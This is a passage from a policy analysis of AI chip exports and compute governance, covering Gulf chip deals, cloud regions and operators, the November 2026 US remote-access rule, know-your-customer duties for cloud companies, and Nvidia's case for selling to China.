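The plans grew much larger during Trump's visit in May 2025. Hancock (2026), in *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk*, describes a campus in Abu Dhabi that would eventually draw 5 gigawatts of power. G42 is developing Stargate UAE, the 1-gigawatt cluster at the centre of the campus, with American companies, including Nvidia. Press reports at the time put the preliminary agreement at 500,000 chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 and the rest for American companies. Saudi Arabia launched a state-backed AI company, Humain, during the same trip.

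Much less has been built than announced. *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reported on 8 December 2026 that the campus's first two buildings were complete. In Saudi Arabia, a cluster of AMD chips is serving customers, according to Telecompaper's *AMD, Cisco and Humain say Saudi AI infrastructure goes live*.

| Country | Announced | Authorised by Washington | Built or running |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | 5 GW campus | 35,000 GB300s for G42 (2025); no licence needed for approved buyers since July 2026 | Two buildings, 200 MW |
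| Saudi Arabia | 600,000 Nvidia chips | 35,000 GB300s for Humain (2025) | AMD cluster, size undisclosed |
| Qatar | 300,000 chips by the end of 2028 | Up to 300,000, under the November 2026 deal | No figure published |

The two Abu Dhabi buildings could power about 65,000 to 100,000 chips, assuming each chip needs 2 to 3 kilowatts, including cooling. This is an upper limit, because a finished building may still be half empty.

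Humain's authorisation covers about 6% of the Nvidia chips it said it would buy. In October 2026 it announced plans with Nvidia for about 27,000 GPUs and up to 84 megawatts of capacity, including 50 megawatts for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). The following month it signed loans worth up to $667 million with a Saudi state fund, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). The smaller loan pays for about 25 megawatts of GPUs, while the larger one pays for grid connections that could serve a gigawatt, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026). That would make sense if Saudi Arabia expects electricity to limit its computing capacity more than chips or licences.

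In July 2026, the United States greatly eased its controls on AI chip exports to the UAE. The UAE government and approved companies can now receive AI chips without a licence under the rule *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026). *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) lists G42, its subsidiary Core42, Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI among those companies. The UAE is the only country in its new export group that doesn't belong to any of the multilateral export control regimes.

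Suppliers gain a lot from this rule, but the UAE seems to have done most of the lobbying for it. The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war*, which relays *Wall Street Journal* reporting, says that Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the national security adviser who controls G42, had lobbied for chips for years. Emirati officials then went directly to the White House after the war with Iran began. BIS justified the new treatment partly by the UAE's help in that war and its investments in the United States. The UAE also promised to match its own AI data centres with investment in American ones. Senator Elizabeth Warren pointed to Tahnoon's secret purchase of 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. The White House denies any conflict of interest.

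The security conditions have changed. To keep their status, G42 and Core42 must become American companies by 6 April 2027 or apply again. The approvals don't override controls on particular uses, so G42 would still need a licence for chips it meant to rent to Chinese customers above the limit in the November 2026 remote access rule. *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese* (Mattone, 2026) cites critics who fear that Emirati computing power could be rented to Beijing, and the licence requirement partly addresses that concern. But licensing used to let officials debate each large shipment beforehand, and a former Commerce official told Freifeld that there would no longer be room for that debate.

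### South Korea and Kenya

South Korean companies can buy AI chips without a licence, so the country didn't need to negotiate with Washington. In October 2025, Nvidia announced that the South Korean government and four of the country's largest companies would deploy more than 260,000 of its GPUs. About 50,000 were for the government's programme, 60,000 for the internet company Naver, and around 50,000 each for Samsung, SK and Hyundai. The government had also chosen Korean teams to build national models and offered them computing power. South Korea is therefore on course for something close to all four kinds of sovereign AI.

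Nvidia has more discretion in South Korea than in the Gulf because no official has to approve the sale. Its finance chief, Colette Kress, said in December 2026 that demand still exceeded supply, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia CFO Reaffirms 75% Fiscal 2028 Revenue-Growth Outlook After Huang’s Return* (2026). But South Korea has strong bargaining power because SK hynix and Samsung make most of the high-bandwidth memory that Nvidia needs. Israel has a similar arrangement but lacks that advantage. Nvidia's partners plan to use more than 200,000 GPUs there by 2030, according to Morningstar's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026).

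Kenya can also import AI chips without a licence, but it has very few. At full size, Stargate UAE would use power equal to over 40% of Kenya's peak electricity demand, which is about 2.4 gigawatts. In May 2024, Microsoft and G42 announced a geothermal-powered data centre in Kenya, starting with 100 megawatts. Kenya would host that capacity but not own it. For most poor countries, money and electricity matter far more than American export policy, and a supplier that sells to whoever can pay will leave them out even if it never decides to exclude them.

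### Whether wider sales make AI safer

Critics worry that wider sales will enable more actors to build dangerous AI in places where outsiders have less oversight. The hardware is already on its way. By TPP, G42's 35,000 GB300s could handle nearly three 90-day training runs of 10²⁶ operations each at the same time. QAI's 100,000 chips could handle about eight if they are equally fast. Neither company has a research staff comparable to that of OpenAI or Anthropic, so neither is about to overtake those labs. But a government a year or two behind could still train models with capabilities that worried people when the leading developers first reached them.

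Sales also put valuable models in more places where someone might steal or attack them. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, told the *Wall Street Journal* that being a great partner against Iran didn't prove that the UAE could keep a data centre secure. Iranian drones had damaged Amazon data centres in the Gulf that March. The UAE may also become a supplier itself, since G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, has presented AI services as a possible export business (EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*).

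This argument is weaker for chips that American companies operate. When OpenAI rents a cluster in Abu Dhabi, the number of frontier developers stays the same, but a second government gains physical power over some of OpenAI's computing. That could make a future agreement to slow AI development harder to enforce, or it could give that government a reason to join the agreement.

Supporters of wider sales reply that the Gulf states will build AI anyway, and that it's better if they use American hardware. A country that depends on Nvidia for replacements, software and the next generation of chips has a reason to stay on good terms with Washington. There is some evidence for this. G42 gave up its Huawei equipment to work with Microsoft, and Qatar accepted checks on its customers and on remote access. In November 2026, Israel, the UAE and Qatar signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains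 as part of Pax Silica, an American-led group (Al-Monitor's *Middle East allies sign US AI pact as Nvidia crisis clouds* (2026)). The declaration mostly proposes working groups, so it may have little effect.

CSIS adds that strict terms can drive away even close partners, citing the F-35 fighter jet. Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have had second thoughts about the jet, partly because they fear American control through its software. But a country that rejects the F-35 can buy a good European jet instead, and Gulf states had no similar alternative for chips in mid-2025. In June 2025 a senior Commerce official estimated that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, most of them for China. A Gulf state that turned down Nvidia and AMD at that time had nowhere else to buy several hundred thousand advanced chips. The threat to buy from China will become more credible as Chinese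 production grows, but in 2025 it was a poor reason to offer generous terms.

The leverage argument also works only if Washington keeps something back. Licensing each shipment gives it regular opportunities to ask for better behaviour, but the July 2026 rule gave up most of those for the UAE. Washington kept the April 2027 deadline and could still reverse the rule, though taking away an ally's chips is much harder than delaying them. The conditions it has made public concern theft, diversion and customers, and don't require QAI or G42 to test a model for dangerous capabilities before releasing it. American hardware may well bring American security standards with it, but so far there's little sign that it brings standards for the safety of the models themselves.

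### Suppliers' influence in the Gulf

Nvidia could legally have refused to sell to G42 and Humain after Washington authorised the chips, and it could have afforded to. At an assumed $35,000 each, 35,000 chips come to about $1.2 billion, or two days of Nvidia's revenue at the time, and other customers were waiting. All 600,000 chips that Humain wanted would have come to about $21 billion, but spread over several years.

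It's much less clear that a refusal would have changed the result. Humain already runs AMD chips, and its partners also include Qualcomm and Amazon's cloud business, according to Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026). These suppliers would gladly have taken Nvidia's place. The Gulf states would have had fewer or slower chips for a while, and both governments would have been angry with Nvidia.

Nvidia might instead have influenced the decision to authorise the chips. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute told Hancock that Huang mattered a lot as the "main driver", but that the deals rested on agreements between governments. The timing of the Qatar deal gives some support to the view that government agreements were decisive, since Commerce announced it less than two weeks after Huang resigned amid a scandal in mid-November 2026. Washington evidently didn't need him in office to approve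 the largest Gulf sale yet, though he may have helped with it beforehand.

The case that Microsoft made a difference is stronger. The company could easily have judged G42 too risky in 2024, and few others could have offered G42 a large investment, a cloud business and credibility in Washington together. Without Microsoft, G42 might have kept its Chinese equipment longer and would probably have waited longer for American chips.

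Washington can authorise 200,000 chips for American-run data centres in Qatar, but the hyperscalers still choose whether to build them. If one company declines, another may build instead. If they all decide they would earn more by putting their chips in Texas, Qatar will get at most the 100,000 chips meant for QAI.

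## Where the chips are located and who uses them from abroad

If an American company builds a data centre in Qatar, the United States and Qatar will both have some power over it. Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025), in *AI Compute Sovereignty*, distinguish three ways a country can control AI computing: the data centre is on its territory, one of its companies owns the data centre, or one of its companies supplies the chips. Very few countries have all three kinds of control.

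### Territory, operator and chip vendor

If a Singaporean cloud company runs Nvidia chips in a data centre in the Malaysian state of Johor, Malaysia can send inspectors, cut off the electricity or close the site. Singapore can pass laws that bind the company wherever it operates. The United States can stop the company from getting more chips. Malaysia has the most power in an emergency, but the operator decides who may log in from day to day, so Singapore's power over the operator may be more useful at other times. An American export ban doesn't stop chips that are already running, and hurts the operator only when it needs new ones.

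In *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wu and Hawkins (2024) made the first map of the territorial kind of control. In October 2023 they went through the websites of six large cloud companies (Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent) and listed every cloud region, a cluster of connected data centres that customers can choose to rent from. They also recorded which Nvidia chips each region offered. Of the 187 regions, 101 offered AI chips, and these were in 30 countries. China had 27 and the United States had 22, which together was almost as many as the other 28 countries combined.

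The chips varied widely in age. Only eight American regions and one Dutch region offered the H100, then the newest. Besides the United States and China, 15 countries had the H100 or the A100, released in 2020, and Lehdonvirta and colleagues called this group the "Compute North". Another 13, including Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, had only the V100, released in 2017, which can run finished models but is slow at training new ones. The researchers called these countries the "Compute South" and the rest the "Compute Desert". A government in the Compute North could require a developer to pass an audit before training a model there, while one in the Compute South could at best decide which models run locally.

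The map counts regions, so a region with a hundred H100s looks the same as one with fifty thousand. Lehdonvirta and colleagues interviewed ten experts, including three from the cloud companies, but none would or could tell them the number of chips. The census also left out Google's TPUs and private clusters. Its finding that no AI chips were for rent in the United Arab Emirates or Qatar is already out of date.

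The same researchers repeated the census for their 2025 paper, adding three European cloud companies. According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, they found 132 regions with AI chips in 33 countries, and 24 of those countries had chips suitable for training. Brazil was the only host country in South America, and South Africa was the only one in Africa. The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded* reports that American companies ran 87 of the regions. Since 26 regions were in the United States, American companies must have run at least 61 of the 106 regions elsewhere.

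Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) found a similar result with a different method in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*. They searched news articles, government announcements and industry reports, and found 775 data-centre projects outside the United States, spread across 123 countries and worth $360 billion in total. American companies operated 18% of the projects but 48% of their total value. Companies from the host country operated 11% of the value, and Chinese companies 5%. The researchers couldn't identify an operator for the remaining 36%, so American companies operated about three-quarters of the value with a known operator. Many of the projects were only planned, and Chinese projects are probably undercounted because China publishes less about them.

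| Basis of control | Who has it | What that government can do |
|---|---|---|
| Territory | 33 countries with AI cloud regions | Inspect the site, cut its power, close it |
| Operator's nationality | Mainly the United States, China and a few European countries | Order the operator to refuse a customer or hand over records |
| Chip vendor's nationality | The United States and China | Stop new chips and support |

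American companies supply over 95% of the AI chips, according to Voronoi's *The World's AI Compute Hubs*, so control over chip supply belongs almost entirely to Washington. A country that wants to avoid that control has to buy from China or go without the chips. Control over cloud services is easier to change. The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act aims to keep non-European companies from running cloud services for sensitive work, according to Tech Policy Press' *Which AI Sovereignty Are You Buying*.

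Richardson and colleagues argue that operators give Washington a legal hold over chips that have already left the country, which export controls don't provide. But a legal hold doesn't guarantee control. If Malaysia ordered an American operator to keep a customer's service running and Washington ordered it to stop, the company would have to break one country's law, and Malaysia would have police there to enforce its order.

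### What draws operators to a site

A data centre needs electricity, cooling, land and good network connections. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) argues that these needs are now the main constraint on where AI can run, and that good software can't make up for a region's lack of spare grid capacity or water.

How soon an operator can get electricity usually matters more than its price. Suppose a chip costs $35,000, draws 2.5 kilowatts including cooling, and rents for $2 an hour. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, its electricity costs about $2,200 a year. If the chip waits a year in a warehouse for a grid connection, the operator loses about $17,500 in rent. Equipment taxes also matter, since a 10% import tax on the chip would cost more than a year of its electricity.

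Distance from the chips matters less for training than for other uses. A person talking to a voice assistant notices a short delay, but a three-month training run works just as well from another continent. Several of the experts whom Lehdonvirta and colleagues interviewed thought this helped explain why the best chips were concentrated in the United States. The first big developers were there, cloud companies built large clusters for them, and developers elsewhere found it easy enough to send their work there. The same tolerance for distance lets a developer who can't get chips at home train at a site almost anywhere.

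Malaysia and Singapore show how these factors combine. Singapore has excellent network cables and a business-friendly legal system but very little land. Its government stopped approving new data centres in 2019 because data centres were using so much electricity, and began allowing a few in 2022. The Malaysian state of Johor, across a narrow strait, had spare land and power, and Malaysia offered tax breaks. Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026).

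American export rules also made Johor more attractive to Chinese technology companies, which the rules were meant to restrain. Until November 2026, a cloud company based in Malaysia or Singapore could import Nvidia's best chips without a licence, while a company in China could not. Demand from Chinese technology companies has fuelled the region's data-centre boom, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia reportedly blocks AI server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia* (2026).

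### Why shipment controls missed remote access

A Chinese developer who rents chips in Johor uploads its data and code, runs the training job from Beijing and downloads the finished model, all without moving the chips. Even a model with a trillion parameters takes up only about a terabyte at 8 bits per parameter, so it fits on a laptop's drive.

American export law regulates the movement of goods, software and technology, and computing time is none of these. In January 2009, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued an opinion that providing computing power through the cloud fell outside its regulations, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS reaffirmed this in 2014. At that time, few people expected renting out a computer to be as sensitive as exporting it.

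An exporter needed a licence to sell Nvidia chips to ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent company, for its own data centre in Malaysia, because of where ByteDance has its headquarters. But if a Singaporean company bought the same chips, put them in the same building and rented them all to ByteDance, it could argue that no licence was needed. The November 2026 rule suggests that some of these older arrangements were already illegal, though Morrison Foerster calls the rule's assertions on this point "significant but contestable".

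In September 2024 the US House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would have extended export law to remote access, but the Senate didn't take it up before that Congress ended.

Renting out chips is arguably better than selling them, because a cloud company can cut off a customer who misbehaves and keep the hardware away from Chinese military sites. But the company can't take back a model that the customer has already downloaded, so rental gives better control over a developer's future work than over its finished work.

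### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released its interim final rule on 15 November 2026, and it took effect four days later. BIS (2026) acknowledged in its announcement that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had never seen this arrangement before. Suppliers that had spent years building relationships with BIS officials may have had less say than usual.

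The rule gets around the old opinion on cloud computing by regulating the chips instead of the rental. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule also covers those companies' foreign subsidiaries, as the older headquarters test did.

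"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s (12,000,000 ÷ 15,840). For Nvidia's newer GB300, the limit is at most 300 chips, or about four racks. At 40% of peak speed, 760 H100s would need more than ten years for a training run of 10²⁶ operations. The limit is much less strict for a developer willing to be a year or two behind. DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which are as fast as H100s by this measure. On 760 chips, that run would take about five months instead of two.

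The rule adds up capacity across "linked data centres", meaning sites that share resources, balance their workloads and replicate data as a unified whole, so an operator can't avoid the limit by splitting the chips between neighbouring buildings. Sites with no such links seem to count separately, so a Chinese company could perhaps rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected providers. That would work well for running hundreds of small experiments but poorly for training one very large model, which requires the chips to exchange data constantly.

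The licence requirement also covers a later change of use. If a data centre in Thailand buys chips for local banks and then moves them to a Chinese customer above the limit, it may need a licence even though the original sale didn't. This applies whether or not the company holding the chips took part in that sale. The rule also covers indirect provision, such as renting through an intermediary, according to 박 (2026), in *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단*.

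Data centres that were already serving such customers above the limit have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence, or they "face future export restrictions". Commercial recommendation systems, such as the software that picks videos on a social media app, are exempt. The public can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027.

A separate part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the final user is, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. It exempts buyers with a headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States if the exporter files reports, which Stan says are monthly. The exemption applies only to this country-based licence, so an American cloud company in Johor would still need a licence for new chips if it intended to rent more than 12 million TPP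 to Chinese companies.

The rule also makes it harder for a foundry or packaging company to show that a chip isn't a controlled AI chip when its designer lacks US approval.

### Who gains from the exclusion for American companies

The hyperscalers gain most. The five biggest are all American and can keep sending chips to their data centres in the five countries, while local rivals have to apply for licences and wait. When chips are scarce, a buyer delayed by a few months can lose its place in the queue. A bank or government ministry that needs computing now will probably rent it from whoever has it.

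American neoclouds benefit in the same way. CoreWeave is based in New Jersey and Nebius in Amsterdam, so if both wanted to build in Malaysia, only Nebius would need a country licence. The exclusion could also help G42 if it becomes an American company.

A rule that pushes the Southeast Asian market towards the hyperscalers is less favourable to Nvidia than to them. Nvidia may lose little revenue at first, because it can sell the chips elsewhere while demand exceeds supply. But the rule would make it depend more on the hyperscalers, which design rival chips, and less on the neoclouds it has helped to finance, which give it a wider range of buyers.

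None of this shows that the hyperscalers asked for the exclusion. Washington had its own good reason to grant it, since it can subpoena an American company, inspect its records and prosecute its managers much more easily than it can a Malaysian one. The rejected AI Diffusion Rule, written by a different administration, also gave American hyperscalers better terms. Either way, host countries like Malaysia will still have the data centers, but American companies will probably run more of them.

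### The shipment halt in Southeast Asia

Within ten days of the rule's release, Dell and Supermicro, which build servers around Nvidia's chips, told buyers in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia that Nvidia wouldn't let their orders ship. TechSpot, citing the *Financial Times*, reported that Nvidia and its partners were still working out how to comply and that nobody knew how long the halt would last. Brazil wasn't among the countries named. Nvidia declined to comment.

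Nvidia recorded $104 billion of revenue through its Singapore subsidiary in 2025, nearly half of its total revenue for fiscal 2026. That figure greatly overstates what Singapore and its neighbours buy, because the subsidiary also handles some sales to Taiwan and China. Even so, a company would be reluctant to halt shipments to four growing markets.

For most local buyers, the halt reflects the law rather than supplier influence, since Nvidia can't lawfully ship to them until somebody has a licence. If the halt includes American-owned buyers, for whom the country rule requires only reports, Nvidia is being more cautious than it legally has to be. It also has some choice about how hard it works on licence applications and which applicants it helps first.

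Customers are already affected. An executive at a cloud company told the *Financial Times* that the 90-day period had started but nobody knew how to apply, causing "sheer chaos in the region". Aolani, a Singaporean cloud company, had planned to lease advanced chips to ByteDance. Some of its bankers have stopped issuing about $500 million in credit they had agreed to provide.

The host governments have been careful to avoid a confrontation. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said on 18 November that data-centre operators should comply. His government had said the week before that it was considering a law to oversee data centres and their use of advanced chips, 박 reported. Ong Kian Ming, a former deputy trade minister, told Bloomberg that the rule would reduce demand for AI computing at existing and new data centres in Southeast Asia.

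Singapore's government was still studying the details of the new US rules, according to *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026). *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (Ang, 2026) reports that the government called the country a "trusted international business hub" and said it didn't condone companies using their association with Singapore to get around other countries' laws. Both governments have a strong reason to be polite because, according to Stan, Washington may respond to countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new licence requirements or Entity List designations.

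Enforcing the rule will be difficult. A 100-megawatt data centre can hold more than 30,000 modern chips, so a Chinese customer could exceed the limit while using less than 1% of the site. An inspector walking through the building would see nothing unusual. Ownership can also be hard to trace, because a Chinese company can rent through a new third-country firm whose documents don't make its real owner obvious.

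The exemption for recommendation systems creates a further problem. ByteDance needs a huge amount of computing to recommend videos, and the chips that do this can also train language models. Checking whether a customer is keeping to the exemption requires knowing what it runs on the chips.

The 90-day threat is also weakest against operators that don't plan to grow, because Washington can deny them new chips but can't easily switch off the ones they have. Most cloud companies want to grow, so the threat should work on them. A company that Chinese customers had set up for a single project might accept getting no new chips.

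### What a cloud company can see

Since BIS can't watch thousands of data centres, the rule depends heavily on the companies that run them. In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Lennart Heim and colleagues proposed using cloud companies as intermediaries between governments and AI developers. The companies could secure customers' models, keep records for regulators, check developers' claims about their computing use, and cut off developers that break the rules. Lehdonvirta and colleagues note that a government could apply such checks when a developer's code and data arrive at the data centre.

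A cloud company knows a good deal without looking at anything private. It has the customer's billing details, and it knows how many chips the customer rents and for how long. From this it can work out the largest training run the customer could have completed:

maximum operations = number of chips × peak speed × rental time

A customer with 1,000 H100s for 30 days could perform at most 1,000 × 990 × 10¹² × 2.6 × 10⁶ ≈ 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations. That is about a fortieth of 10²⁶, so the cloud provider can be sure the customer didn't do a run of that size on its chips. But it can't tell whether the customer rented another 39,000 chips elsewhere. Only a regulator or a shared register could add up the totals from different providers.

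Power use and network traffic give further clues about what a customer is running. Chips in a large training run work at a steady rate for weeks and constantly exchange data with each other, while chips used to answer users' questions are busier during the day. But a cloud provider would have trouble telling from these signs alone whether a customer is training a language model or a recommendation system. The provider could look at the customer's code, but customers would object, and some rent whole machines and encrypt their work so that the provider can't read it.

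For AI safety, the checks Heim and colleagues have in mind could go well beyond China. A cloud company could refuse to start a very large training run until the developer showed that it had done certain safety tests. The November rule includes no such check. It depends on where a customer's parent company has its headquarters and, except for recommendation systems, ignores what the customer is building, so a German developer can rent as many chips as it can afford even if it is reckless.

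### "Know your customer" rules

Banks have to verify who their customers are and where their money comes from, a duty called "know your customer" (KYC). American officials have tried to extend this duty to cloud companies. In January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to write rules requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers. His main concern was hackers who rented American servers. President Biden's executive order on AI in October 2023 added a duty to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks.

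In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that combined customer identity checks with an AI reporting duty. American cloud companies would have had to collect names, addresses, payment details and IP addresses from foreign customers, and make sure that their foreign resellers did the same. The Biden administration left office a year later without finalizing the rule. On his first day back in office, Trump revoked the Biden order that the AI reporting duty was based on. The identity checks were based on an earlier order of Trump's own, which the revocation didn't affect.

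Even if Commerce had finished the rule, it would have missed much of the market in Johor because it covered only American companies and their resellers. A Singaporean company renting out its own chips would not have had to check anyone. The November 2026 rule reaches such companies because they need new chips, but it does not prescribe how they should identify their customers.

Other parts of the export rules also contain know-your-customer (KYC) duties. The January 2026 Federal Register policy on H200s makes the Chinese recipient responsible for screening remote users on the US government's behalf, though the recipient may have little reason to be thorough. Norway has taken a simpler approach, requiring data-centre operators to register with the government and give basic details of their capacity and workloads.

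### The commercial case against asking

Finding out who owns a large customer costs a cloud provider little compared with the value of the contract. Renting 760 H100s at $2 an hour each costs about $13 million a year, so the provider can afford a few days of a lawyer's time to check. Checking every student who rents one chip with a credit card would cost far more relative to the rent, but a sensible rule on frontier AI wouldn't need to cover them.

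The bigger cost is losing the customer. If one cloud company in Singapore asks difficult questions and a local competitor doesn't, a Chinese developer will go to the competitor. The careful company loses the revenue, and the developer still gets its chips. This is a good argument for applying the duty to every cloud company. It's a much weaker excuse for not asking during a shortage, when the company could rent the same chips to someone else.

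Customers also have good reasons to want privacy. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all develop AI themselves, so a start-up that rents computing power from them won't want them to study how it trains its models. A government customer may want privacy even more. Cloud companies therefore promise not to inspect customers' workloads, and a company that began doing so could lose honest customers as well as dishonest ones.

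The law also discourages exporters from investigating. The November licence duty depends on what the exporter knows, so a company that investigates may discover that it has to give up a profitable contract, while one that asks a few routine questions and accepts the answers will often look innocent.

A cloud company caught evading the controls could lose more than one contract, though. One expert whom Lehdonvirta and colleagues interviewed thought that public cloud companies would avoid doing so openly, because it could endanger their business with Nvidia. Aolani's experience suggests that lenders can exert similar pressure. If banks start to demand a customer list before they pay for chips, cloud companies will have a commercial reason to ask who is renting the chips.

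## The argument for selling advanced chips to China

The November 2026 rule makes it much harder for Chinese developers to rent advanced chips. Nvidia has argued for years that the United States would do better to sell chips to them. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Taken together, Nvidia's public statements make roughly this argument:

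1. China will build advanced AI whether or not it can buy American chips.
2. Refusing to sell speeds up China's own chip industry.
3. Selling keeps Chinese developers on American technology.
4. Revenue from China pays for research that keeps American chips ahead.
5. So selling advanced chips to China makes the United States more secure.

Huang made several of these points on an earnings call in May 2025, saying that China already had AI and that shielding Chinese chipmakers from American competition only strengthened them abroad. In his written statement to the Senate in December 2026, he kept only the general principle that the world's AI infrastructure should be "built on American technology" and didn't ask for permission to sell to China.

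Even if the first four claims are true, the argument holds only if the United States gains more from these effects than it loses by giving a rival more computing power. The loss comes first, because a chip sold this year can train models this year, while any damage to Chinese chipmakers would build up slowly. Someone who expects AI to outperform human experts by 2030 should therefore find the argument much weaker than someone who expects that to take until 2050.

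### Whether China would build AI anyway

China does build AI without free access to American chips, but the argument that it will build AI anyway leaves out how good the AI is and how soon it arrives. Chinese developers have repeatedly said that a shortage of chips holds them back. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that money had never been a problem for the company, but bans on advanced chips were. In January 2026 Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, complained that OpenAI could devote huge amounts of computing power to research while Alibaba used most of its own to serve customers.

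After reports in November 2026 alleged that Huang had had a relationship with a suspected Chinese spy, Chinese companies tried to rent more Nvidia capacity abroad because they feared that Washington would cut them off, according to The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). This suggests that they did not have enough good chips at home.

Nvidia could reply that the shortage only delays Chinese developers. If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a developer with a sixth of the chips is only about a year behind. But developers also need chips to run their trained models. A country short of chips might match last year's best model and still be unable to run millions of copies of it as agents, and much of the economic and military value probably comes from doing that.

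Some safety advocates want to limit China's access to chips because a longer American lead would give the leading labs time to slow down and test their models before anyone overtook them. The lead helps only if the labs use it that way, and no export rule requires them to. China might also have less reason to join an agreement to slow AI development if it couldn't get American chips.

### Whether refusing sales speeds up Chinese chipmaking

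Huang said in May 2025 that Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI chip market had fallen from about 95% to 50% in four years, and that export controls had spurred on its Chinese rivals. Critics answer that Beijing wanted its own chip industry long before the controls, and set up a national chip investment fund in 2014. Nvidia can fairly reply that Beijing's subsidies achieved little in AI chips while companies like Alibaba preferred to buy from Nvidia. The controls sent customers to Huawei that it couldn't have won by competing.

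Huawei can't serve all of them, though. Its Ascend 910C chip performs about 800 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 12,800, about 80% of the Nvidia H200's. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of these chips in 2026. That many chips would equal roughly 485,000 H100s, or 3% of the computing capacity that Epoch AI estimates was operating worldwide at the end of 2025. Huawei's roadmap gave the next chip, the Ascend 950, a TPP of only 8,000, which suggests the company was struggling to get enough advanced silicon.

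Manufacturing capacity limits the supply of Chinese AI chips. SMIC, the Chinese foundry that makes Huawei's chips, can't buy ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, and Chinese companies are only beginning to make high-bandwidth memory. When Huawei already sells every chip it can make, more orders from Alibaba don't increase production. But over several years, reliable customers help Huawei and SMIC pay for more factories, so Nvidia's claim is more plausible for 2030 than for 2027.

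Beijing has restricted imports of the H200 to reduce China's dependence on American technology, even though Chinese companies want more computing power, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). A government has no reason to protect its chipmakers from imports that wouldn't hurt them, so Beijing apparently agrees with Nvidia that large American sales would slow Huawei down. But Beijing can prevent those sales whatever Washington does, which weakens Nvidia's argument. It can let in enough chips to relieve the worst shortages and stop before they do Huawei much harm.

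### Whether sales keep Chinese developers on American technology

Most AI developers write their software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. Moving to Huawei's chips means rewriting and retesting a lot of code, often with worse tools. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a new model on Huawei chips, run into persistent technical problems and gone back to Nvidia chips for training. If Chinese developers had to make Huawei's chips work, they would improve Huawei's software. They might then release free models that run best on Huawei hardware, which would give other countries a new reason to buy it.

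Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said in July 2025 that America should sell China enough chips for its developers to get "addicted to the American technology stack". According to the *Financial Times*, the remark offended Chinese leaders and helped to prompt official guidance against buying Nvidia's chips.

It's also unclear how Washington would use China's dependence. The obvious use would be to cut China off later, but China would keep the chips it had already bought, and Nvidia would have more revenue to lose. Renting out chips located abroad also keeps Chinese developers on CUDA, and it lets the operator stop the service. Renting would have been a better way to get the benefits Lutnick described, though the November 2026 rule now prevents much of it.

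### Whether American research needs the revenue

Revenue from China matters much less to Nvidia than it once did. China brought in about $17 billion, or 13% of Nvidia's revenue, in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025. In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed data-centre products there, about 2% of its revenue.

Nvidia spent $61.2 billion buying back its shares in nine months, so it isn't short of money for research. Huang has put the potential Chinese market at $50 billion a year, which would be about 11% of Nvidia's revenue at its current rate. But as long as Nvidia can't make enough chips to meet demand, many of those sales would replace sales to other customers, so the gain would be well below $50 billion.

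For Nvidia in 2026, this claim is the weakest part of the argument. It would be stronger in a slump, when Nvidia would have spare chips and fewer buyers, and it is stronger for smaller suppliers and for companies that depend more on China.

### From the A800 to the H20

Washington and Nvidia have repeatedly changed which chips China can buy. Nvidia first responded to the controls by redesigning its products as the A800 and H800. When BIS blocked sales of both in October 2023, Nvidia designed the H20.

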